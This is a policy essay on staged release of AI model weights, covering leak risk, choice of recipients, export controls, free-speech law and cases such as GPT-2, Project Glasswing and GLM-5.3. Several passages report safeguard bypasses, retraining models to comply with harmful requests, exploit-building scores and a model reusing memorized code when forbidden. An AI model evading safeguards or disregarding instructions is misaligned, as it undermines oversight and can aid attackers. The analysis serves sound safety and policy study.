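A leaked model usually reaches fewer people than a published one. Reputable hosts can refuse to offer it, businesses avoid building on it, and the leaked version may have rounded weights or come without instructions. Larger models are also harder to run. 4chan users claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines within days, but few of them could run a model that needs eleven H100 GPUs. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

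Those actors are also the least deterred by the lack of a licence. The article *Runaway LLaMA* points out that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules. A Stanford team that had built a model called Alpaca on LLaMA, for example, held back its weights while it discussed releasing them with Meta. A leak can therefore cause much of the harm of publication while providing far less of the benefit.

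A leak can do more harm than publication. A developer that plans to publish can warn defenders and leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, whereas a leak comes without notice. The leaked model may also be more dangerous than a published one if it is a helpful-only version made for testing, because nobody has to spend time removing safeguards.

The effect of a leak depends on what the developer would otherwise have done with the model. Stable Diffusion leaked days before its planned release, so the leak gave people who wanted to misuse it only a short head start. A leak does the most damage when limited sharing reveals a danger that persuades the developer to withhold the model from the public.

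We can add the risk of a leak to the earlier invented example of a two-month stage, where waiting prevented 2.5 units of harm on average and lost 1 unit of benefit, for a gain of 1.5. We assume that a leak does as much harm as publication and that recipients delete their copies when the stage ends. If 50 recipients each have a 1% annual risk of a leak, the chance of a leak during the stage is 8%, which reduces the harm prevented to 2.3 units and the gain to 1.3. With 500 recipients, the chance is 57%, the harm prevented falls to about 1.1 units, and almost no gain remains. If the recipients keep their copies after the developer decides not to publish, the risk continues to grow for as long as they hold them.

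## Who chooses the recipients

Whoever picks the recipients of a model's weights strongly influences how likely a leak is and who benefits while the public waits. So far, developers have mostly chosen the recipients themselves. In June 2026 the US government began to take part in choosing, but only for models that stayed on their developers' servers. A body independent of both could probably choose more fairly by using published criteria, but there is no public record of such a body choosing recipients for a leading model.

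### The developer, the government or an independent body

A developer knows its own model best and can approve an applicant within a day. It also has good reason to avoid careless recipients, because it loses a valuable asset if the weights leak. But it may turn away rivals and critics who pose no danger to the public, and a private company can usually do so without explaining why.

Government officials may know things that a developer cannot, such as which companies are fronts for a foreign intelligence service. They can also notice when one suspicious applicant approaches several developers. But a government can favour its friends, and its own agencies may want the model. Anthropic's negotiations with the administration in June over who could use its new models show the difficulty. At the time, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and the company was suing the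 government, according to the Associated Press report published by WPXI.

Özcan and colleagues want risk assessment, not ideology or commercial pressure, to determine how widely a developer shares a model. An independent body could choose recipients on the same principle. It would publish its criteria, apply them to every developer's models, and tell unsuccessful applicants which criteria they had failed to meet. But it would need money, probably from the developers, and would not see secret intelligence. It also could not make a developer hand over weights unless a law or contract gave it that power.

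Dividing the choice among three parties may work best, because nobody could then draw up the whole list in private. The independent body would decide who receives the weights, the government could object to a named applicant on security grounds, and the developer could set security standards that apply to everyone.

### The restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model. Fable has safeguards meant to make it suitable for the public, and Anthropic lifts some of them in Mythos. On 12 June, days after both came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use them. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) notes that the requirement applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's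 foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government did not publish the letter, so its reasons are known mainly from other people's accounts. A researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that might help someone carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The legal grounds included a risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to a single source, officials also feared that a China-linked group had used Mythos and might copy its abilities (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern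 with the company.

Anthropic also said the weakness affected models that had been on sale for months. It had not received evidence of any bypass "that led to a harmful result", The National reported. At least 100 AI executives, cybersecurity experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to express concern. Alex Stamos had found that other public models could do everything in Amazon's research. He said some of those models were Chinese, and argued that the order would therefore hurt the United States in its race with China.

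On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but in mid-July Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

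OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day of the second letter. At the government's request, it first previewed the model to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The Associated Press described the partners as approved by the administration, which would give officials a stronger role than just receiving a list of names. OpenAI did not name the partners. It called the preview a short-term step and objected to making it the normal process, saying that would keep the model from developers, businesses, security professionals and partners abroad. Sam Altman accepted the case for extensive testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to a Reuters report published by TechCentral.

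These events are good evidence of how a government might choose recipients under pressure. The government decided quickly and in private, and published no criteria that an organisation outside the lists could try to meet. The events are weaker evidence about sharing weights, because the model was hosted, so the government could shut foreigners out and let some back in two weeks later. A mistake in choosing who receives weights is much harder to correct, so the criteria have to be in place before anyone receives them.

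### Fair criteria

Applicants should first describe a project that needs the weights and explain why a fine-tuning API or remote white-box access would not be enough. This would rule out many applicants, since many studies and most products can use a hosted service. It would not stop someone who lies skillfully about their purpose, because they can copy an honest laboratory's proposal.

Security is easier to check. An applicant could show where it will store the weights, how many people can read them, and which of RAND's five security levels it meets. The required level should depend on the model and be the same for every applicant. Universities would complain, with some justification, that only rich institutions can pass. Poorer applicants could work in a secure room at the developer's site or through a shared research service, so they wouldn't have to protect a copy themselves.

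Track record means how the applicant has handled dangerous or confidential material before. It is probably the best guide to how careful they will be, but newcomers have no record. They could start with a less capable model or work under an institution that has a track record. The criteria should state that criticizing the developer does not count against an applicant.

Nationality is the most contentious criterion, and it was the only one in the order of 12 June. Governments use it because a foreign state can put pressure on its citizens, and because a court at home may be unable to punish someone abroad. It is a crude test of an individual, since it would have excluded a careful Canadian engineer in California and admitted an American who reuses passwords. It is also awkward for research because a laboratory may have staff from a dozen countries, and the second letter had to make an exception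 for the partners' foreign employees.

It would be fairer to ask where the weights will be stored, who controls the organisation that holds them, and whether the developer could enforce a contract there. These questions would still exclude some applicants because of where they live, but they address the danger directly, and applicants can change some of the answers, for instance by keeping the weights on a server in another country.

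### Appeals

Organisations left off the lists of June 2026 have no publicly documented way to appeal. When the developer chooses the recipients, a rejected applicant normally has little recourse, because a company can refuse a customer for almost any reason other than illegal discrimination or an abuse of market power.

A refusal by the US government is easier to challenge in principle. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the June order, arguing partly that the government had exceeded its legal powers. But the order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which leaves fewer grounds for a case because it exempts most decisions made under it from the usual federal rules on public consultation and court review.

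An independent body could offer an appeal, with written reasons and a reviewer who took no part in the first decision, but the process could use up most of a stage. Suppose a stage lasts 60 days, the body takes 20 days to decide on an application, and an appeal takes another 30. An applicant who wins then has 10 days with the weights before everyone else gets them. For a short stage, the body would have to settle appeals within about a week, or accept applications well before the stage begins.

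The number of applicants is also a problem. Meta left about 3,800 requests for OPT-175B unapproved. If one in ten of those applicants had appealed and each appeal had taken three hours to review, one full-time reviewer would have needed more than six months.

The applicant should not receive the weights while the appeal continues. An honest laboratory that is wrongly refused loses some weeks of work, but nobody can undo a wrong approval. If the refusal depends on secret intelligence, a reviewer with a security clearance could examine that intelligence, even though the applicant could not.

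### Where export controls bite

Export control law is the closest thing the US government has to an existing tool for requiring developers to share weights in stages instead of publishing them. The law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends particular goods, software or technology abroad. It can also treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted new technologies from that rule, out of concern for American business.

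In June, Commerce went further and treated the use of a hosted model as an export. Mayer Brown's lawyers call this novel. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

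The department has a stronger case with weights, because sending a file abroad fits the ordinary idea of an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the weights of certain advanced closed models, although the Trump administration does not enforce it. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the rule excluded any model whose weights were public. In this respect the rule favoured publication over staged disclosure, since a company could have needed a licence to send its weights privately to one laboratory in India but would not have needed one to publish them for the whole world.

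To require staging, the government would have to remove that exclusion and treat publication as an export to every country. Developers would then need a licence to publish, but could still share weights with Americans whose identity they had checked. Just Security has argued that such checks would destroy the core of open access and do little about misuse within the United States. The second objection is stronger, because an American criminal would pass the check.

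Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only if they are applied at the right points. The clearest is just before publication, when one company holds the file and has something to lose. Officials could send a developer that is about to publish a private letter like the one Anthropic received, and a court might then have to decide whether the law allows it. Hoefer warns that a series of such letters can become a rule that nobody outside the government had a chance to comment on.

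### Whether weights are speech

A developer forced to delay publication could also argue that the government was violating its First Amendment right to free speech. American appeals courts have treated the source code of encryption programs as speech because programmers use code to explain ideas to each other. It is disputed whether weights are similar to source code in this respect.

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the First Amendment does not generally protect sharing weights, since they work mainly as instructions for a machine. People do not read weights to learn what their author thinks. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

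An essay in Lawfare makes the opposing argument that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because they are built from human expression and can produce more of it. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, denying that a chatbot's replies are messages from one person to another but accepting that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

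Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for a rule that targets what a model can do, such as writing working cyberattacks, than for one that targets the opinions in its output. A law that restricted a model's release because of the political opinions in its output would be hard to defend under almost any legal theory.

Even under strict scrutiny, a staging requirement would be easier to defend than a ban. It could apply only to models that fail a defined test, give some people the weights immediately, and end on a fixed date. But courts are particularly suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that film censors must decide quickly and prove the case for any refusal, which a judge must promptly review. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether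 weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. A deadline for decisions and review by a judge would help developers and refused recipients even if courts decide that weights are not speech.

### How far the proposals have gone

As of early November 2026, no American law or regulation is publicly known to require developers to share weights in stages before publishing them. The ENFORCE Act, a bill before Congress in 2024, could have effectively prohibited American developers from releasing open weights, according to *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The NTIA recommended against restrictions that year, and the White House plan of August 2026 exempted American open models even from voluntary testing.

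The American proposals of summer 2026 concerned Chinese models instead. They included making companies liable for hosting these models, and Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". The industry letter of July was partly a reply to these ideas. An article in Tech Policy Press argues, like the letter, that a ban would be a terrible idea, but that open models should still have to meet requirements to reduce risk. As late as 4 November, Meyers and two co-authors (2026) were asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

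On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft would cover the weights of some models with at least 2 trillion parameters, a group that includes Kimi K3, and of some models that rank among the world's top ten. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Exports involving open-source AI would need a licence, but the government promises to grant it automatically or through another simplified procedure.

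Officials allowed a month for comments on the draft. Chinese companies must already register certain transfers of these technologies in advance, including sales and licences to foreign buyers, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) had described an emerging Chinese approach in which developers would release basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. This would be a form of staged release in which the government decides who gets access, mainly by nationality.

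### Countries left out

If the chosen recipients are all in one country, everyone else has to wait for publication or buy hosted access that another government can cut off. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that America could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Saif Khan said at a CNAS event that he expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models as a result, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). American executives trying to sell AI abroad had the same worry, IAPP noted. The State Department replied that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance, which offers little reassurance to countries that want to avoid that dominance.

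Many governments already build on other countries' weights. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (August 2026) counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI. Most of the model projects that disclose what they started from had fine-tuned a foreign open-weight model, and three-fifths of those foreign models were American. About 40% of model projects start from scratch, partly because governments fear being cut off. The resulting models are all far behind the frontier but can still be useful. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model translated them better than one of Meta's Llama models.

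The Chinese draft threatens the other main supply of open weights. In October, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS described it in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open models. The draft restricts transfers of weights but not access through an API, as The Indian Express notes in *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall*. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models as a service, but Beijing would have a say over whether they get the weights, which they need to run the models without depending on the provider.

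A developer could make staging less one-sided by giving a copy of the weights to one trusted institution in each country, though even this would add risk. If institutions in all 67 countries received copies and each had the 1% annual chance of a leak assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% in two months and 49% in a year. Including these institutions for a short stage might be acceptable, but letting them keep the copies indefinitely would be much more dangerous.

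### A publication date in exchange for an antitrust exemption

The Manhattan Institute proposes an antitrust exemption for laboratories that publish evaluated models on a schedule. This would make exclusion from early access easier to bear, because it would probably be temporary. Laboratories want the exemption partly to work together against distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a better one's answers.

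According to the institute, leading laboratories keep even their older weights private partly because they fear distillation, and cooperation under the bargain might reduce that fear. A schedule would also let start-ups, hospitals and foreign governments plan around American models. Many now choose Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones.

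The institute admits that few models may be suitable. Each has to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to its maker's intellectual property. Models would also have to be released fairly quickly. The institute cites the UK AI Security Institute, which found that the best Chinese open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. If an American laboratory waited a year to publish its best model, Chinese developers would probably have overtaken it on those tasks. But cyber ability is also one of the main reasons to hold a model back, so the models most worth publishing would often be the most likely to fail the evaluation.

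A laboratory could also decline the bargain if it valued its secrets more than the exemption. If it accepted, the choice of early recipients would matter less, because rejected applicants would know roughly when the weights were due. But if a model failed its evaluation, there would be no release date, and somebody would still have to decide who could have it.

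## Whether a delay before public release makes it safer

A delay protects people only if something useful happens during it. The developer might discover a danger and withhold the weights, or defenders might fix weaknesses that the model could exploit. Three cases offer some evidence on how often this happens. There is no public record in any of them of a developer finding a new danger during the delay and changing its plans as a result.

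| Model | Length of the wait | Who had access first | What came out of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, largest version (OpenAI) | 14 February to 5 November 2019 | Four research organisations, which studied the model before the public had it | Studies of misuse and detection; OpenAI published the model unchanged |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | From April 2026; the weights remain private | Chosen organisations, with hosted access | Thousands of reports of software flaws, most still without a fix |
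| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August to about 25 August 2026 | Security partners in controlled environments, and paying users with hosted access | A new licence; Z.ai published no results from its safety tests |

### GPT-2

GPT-2 could continue a piece of text convincingly for several paragraphs, which was new in 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The company made four versions and at first published only the smallest, which had 124 million weights. It released the 355-million-weight version in May, the 774-million-weight version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

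Before the last of these releases, OpenAI let researchers at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin study the full GPT-2 model. The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of GPT-2 out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The Middlebury researchers found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

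OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and GPT-2 wrote one in every 100 posts on a website, humans would have written about five out of six flagged posts.

OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and that the full GPT-2 model was only slightly more convincing than the version already public. As supporters of staged release would want, OpenAI gathered evidence and used it to decide whether to release the full model. But the evidence reassured the company without making the model safer, and GPT-2 was too weak to be a hard test of the method.

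The delay also lasted longer than OpenAI's lead. On 22 August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI withheld its model for nearly eleven more weeks, although anyone could already download a close approximation for free.

Because OpenAI published the smaller versions first, it would have had a warning before publishing anything stronger if criminals had taken up the 355-million-weight version. This works only when the smaller model is weak enough to release safely, which is no longer a reasonable assumption. Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3 with 320 billion weights, under a standard open licence. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic gave Flash public information about two known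 flaws, one of them in the Chrome browser. Flash combined them into a working attack after eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40.

### Project Glasswing and the queue for patches

Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing, is the best available test of whether defenders can use a head start. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into attacks and join these into a complete chain. Finding a flaw is often the easier part, because an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory may still need several more steps to take over the machine.

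According to daily.dev's summary of Anthropic's announcement, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were unpatched when Glasswing began. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models find in open-source software. The count shows where work is backlogged.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number of findings |
| --- | --- |
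| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without an outside review. Anthropic knows of fixes for about one reported flaw in eight, and those fixes protect only the users who install them.

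The pace of fixes suggests how much a delay can achieve. Anthropic had counted 97 fixes in late May, so maintainers released about 530 more in the following 23 weeks, or about 23 a week. At that pace, they would need almost four years to fix the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more. This calculation treats all flaws alike, but a few critical ones in widely used software may matter more than thousands of minor ones. Maintainers may also never fix some flaws that are real but harmless in practice.

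Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report. Adding reviewers, or paid help for the volunteers who maintain much open-source software, would therefore do more good than a longer delay. Without such help, maintainers will spend most of a longer delay working through the same queue.

Glasswing could improve security even if maintainers didn't fix every flaw in the queue. They released 629 fixes, and attackers without a comparable model had less chance of finding those flaws first. But Anthropic had no plan to publish the weights, so it could keep them restricted while repairs continued, whereas a developer that has promised to publish in two weeks can restrict them only until then.

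### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and promised to release the weights within two weeks. In the announcement, quoted by noze, Z.ai said that the model had the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that all the improvement came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text. Z.ai's model card lists the gains.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best American model listed |
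| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Complete programming tasks on a computer | 4.6 | 28.3 | 34.6 |
| CyberGym | Trigger a known bug in a program | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turn bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, with credit for partial progress | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Build attacks for 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best American models at triggering known bugs but was well behind them at building attacks. Its developer, Z.ai, ran most of these tests itself. Z.ai also tested Kimi K3, a rival Chinese model, on ExploitBench and scored it at 32.2%, while CAISI, the American government's testing centre, scored it at 32%. This agreement is a small reason to trust Z.ai's method, but it doesn't confirm GLM-5.3's score.

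Z.ai gave selected security partners access to its new model in controlled environments, possibly without giving them the weights, while it tested and strengthened the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Paying users could also use the model from the first day through Z.ai's coding products and API, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The partners therefore had a head start on people who needed the weights, but not on an attacker willing to open an account and evade Z.ai's filters.

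Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI later sponsored a risk framework with Z.ai. According to noze, the delayed weights came out on 25 August, three days early.

### What two weeks could fix

Z.ai said that its models and several security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. At the time of the announcement, 53 were public, and Z.ai was withholding details of the other 2,383 while it notified the projects. According to noze, Z.ai rated 1,097 of the vulnerabilities as critical or high in severity, though My Big Plunge describes the same group as medium to high.

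The figures do not measure what GLM-5.3 could find alone. One Chinese company, Clouditera Security, submitted 1,364 of the findings, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted another 537. Experts had also screened the findings and removed duplicates.

There is no public record of how many of these flaws maintainers fixed before the weights came out, but Anthropic's programme allows a rough estimate. Maintainers in that programme released about 46 fixes every two weeks across 680 projects. If the maintainers of Z.ai's 269 projects worked at the same rate per project, they would have released about 18 fixes in two weeks, covering less than 1% of the flaws under embargo. Even at five times that rate, more than 95% of the flaws would have remained unfixed. Security researchers usually give maintainers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details, more than six times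 as long as Z.ai planned to wait.

Withholding the details of a flaw also gives less protection once the weights are public. An attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 can use it to scan the same 269 projects and may find some of the same flaws. Z.ai's plan to offer free scans to open-source projects could help maintainers find flaws before attackers do, but it would add to their backlog.

Two weeks is more plausible as time for testing, but only seven working days passed between the announcement and 25 August, compared with the 20 that the European Code of Practice treats as suitable for most evaluations. Z.ai may have started testing before it announced the model.

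There is no public record of what the tests found. The model card released with the weights explains how Z.ai obtained the capability scores it had published at the announcement. It contains no measurement of how often the model refuses harmful requests, no test of a version without safeguards and no findings from the security partners. The framework that Z.ai sponsored in November recommends judging open weights by what a well-funded team could get out of them, but Z.ai has published no such test of GLM-5.3. The clearest public change during the wait was to the licence, which gained its security-review condition for large hosting companies.

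### What outsiders found in the published weights

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. It planned to limit the most sensitive security functions to verified users. Of these protections, only the training is included in the weights.

The training seems to have had little effect in at least one independent test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the published weights on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In these three, it moved from one compromised application to other machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed.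 A model may refuse less often when the network is simulated than when it is real, so the lack of refusals does not prove that the training failed everywhere.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 after its release. Kumari reports that the model built complete attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards with fairly simple techniques, and made an altered version that refused less but kept most of its normal abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so it benefits if people see open weights as dangerous. But it was also reporting that a free rival had nearly matched Mythos Preview, which it had considered too dangerous for general release.

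That result suggests that Glasswing gave defenders a head start of roughly four to five months. It began in April, and the weights of a model with similar results on this test were public by the end of August. More than two months later, 629 of the flaws covered by Anthropic's programme had been fixed, so at most that many had been fixed by the end of August.

### How soon rivals catch up

A developer that delays its own model can't stop others from releasing similar ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow cyber tasks, but was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on another set of cyber tests. AISI used these comparisons to estimate that leading open models are four to seven months behind closed ones. CAISI (2026) also matched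 GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind the best models on average. The estimate combined many general benchmarks, so it is less useful for judging the gap in hacking ability. It may also be out of date, because the field changes a lot in a year. China's proposed export controls could widen the gap if they prevent leading developers from publishing their models.

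Each extra month of delay adds less protection than the one before, because a rival is more likely to have already published an equal model. Suppose the chance that a rival publishes such a model is the same every month, and that this takes 5.5 months on average, the middle of AISI's range. A planned delay of *d* months then keeps such a model from the public for an average of 5.5 × (1 − e^(−*d*/5.5)) months, where e is about 2.718.

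| Planned delay | Average time with no equal model in public | Share of the delay that keeps the ability from the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 weeks | 0.48 months | 96% |
| 3 months | 2.3 months | 77% |
| 6 months | 3.7 months | 61% |
| 12 months | 4.9 months | 41% |

Doubling the delay from six months to twelve adds only 1.2 months of protection on average. If rivals always took exactly 5.5 months, waiting longer than that would add no protection. Each month of waiting also gives up some of the benefits of open weights, so a developer of a leading closed model has little reason to delay for more than about half a year because of hacking risk. The limit would be different in biology, where AISI's cyber estimate does not apply and defences take much longer to prepare.

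A useful delay is much shorter for a developer whose model leads only among open models. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June, according to CAISI. Kimi K3 had overtaken it on cyber tasks by late July, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. If an equal open model typically arrives after one month, a two-month delay postpones public access to the ability by only about 26 days on average. Z.ai's two-week delay was reasonable by this standard, though far too short for most patches.

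These two time limits conflict, since maintainers need many months and rivals may allow only one month. A developer often has a usable version of a model for weeks before announcing it, and could ease the conflict by offering defenders that version during those weeks. It could also fund repairs to the few hundred most widely used programs, instead of relying on maintainers to get through thousands of reports in time.

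Defenders gain little from a delay if the model is weaker than the best public models, but its developer still needs time to check that it is weaker.

### Tests that could justify publication

Thinking Machines made such a check before publishing Inkling and Inkling-Small. Besides retraining both models to comply with harmful requests, which revealed no new danger, it relied on two other sets of tests:

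- Its own staff measured dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, along with general misuse and harmful combinations of text, images and sound. The last of these covered 17 languages and included harmless look-alikes, which show whether a model refuses too much.
- Four outside organisations received early access. Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable people. FAR.AI looked for help with weapons and cyberattacks, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

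The retraining test is the most relevant, because Thinking Machines itself says that developers cannot treat refusals as a lasting safeguard in open weights.

The company also considered whether Inkling's ease of customisation, or its ability to handle images and sound, would make harmful abilities easier to use. A model can add risk in this way without containing any new information. The company's essay gives its conclusions without scores, so readers cannot tell how close the results were.

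The comparison with existing models justified publishing Inkling because Inkling was not at the frontier. It could not justify publishing a model ahead of every public one, because it would show an added danger. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier. A developer at the frontier would need evidence that defences had improved, or that the model lacked the dangerous ability even after being retrained for misuse.

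Evaluators also have to check how a model reaches its answers, because marking only the final answers can miss problems. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had deliberately added to open-source code. According to Help Net Security, code memorized in training had helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Such a test can overstate how well a model would find flaws in unfamiliar software. The model also repeatedly reproduced memorized code when Irregular had forbidden it to.

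A developer could publish a hash of its test report before the stage ends, as Anthropic already does for each software flaw it has not yet made public. Outsiders could later confirm that the developer had not rewritten the report to fit its decision. Publishing the hash would cost almost nothing, and the developer could keep details useful to attackers secret until they were safe to release.

Thinking Machines introduced its next model, Inkling 2 Small, as a hosted service in November 2026. It is unclear whether the company has since released the weights. Its published assessment covers only Inkling and Inkling-Small, and the results could be a poor guide to the new model if the training changed in any way.

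### Patching as a condition

Thinking Machines wants defenders to be ready before it widens access, but has not said how it would measure readiness. The number of patches is a poor measure, because a model that finds more flaws will also produce more patches. The share of reported flaws that have a fix is a better measure, but a developer could raise it by reporting fewer flaws.

A developer could check whether a delay has made release safer by testing the restricted model twice. Before the restricted stage, it could choose 100 widely used programs and record how many the model can break into with a fixed amount of computing. Near the end, it could repeat the test on the versions people have installed. If the model breaks into 40 programs at first and 35 two months later, defenders have removed only an eighth of the danger in this sample, and the developer has little reason to claim that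 they are ready. If the second figure is 5, the case for public release is much stronger.

The developer would have to keep the list of 100 programs secret, or maintainers might repair only those. An attacker could also spend far more on computing than the test allowed. Some equipment would stay vulnerable whatever the result, since hospitals and factories often use machines that nobody updates.

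### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer could instead try to train a model that never learns the dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computing, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

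The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and resisted more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Che and colleagues needed 16 or fewer fine-tuning steps to restore much of the dangerous knowledge to models that developers had trained to forget it. The two studies used different models and tests, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but the difference is very large.

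The protection has a serious gap because the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so someone who found the right documents could supply them. The models were also less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, and a larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge. Thinking Machines raises this possibility but expects filtering to help in biology because much of the field consists of specific experimental results that are hard to deduce.

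Filtering seems less suited to hacking, since programmers and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Z.ai calls the cyber ability of its model GLM-5.3 "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected, but Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks. If that practice accounts for much of the gain, a developer could leave it out and publish a safer model that is still good at programming. The ability would be harder to remove if it came mainly from general coding practice. Z.ai could help settle this by training the same base model without the cyber tasks and publishing both sets of scores.

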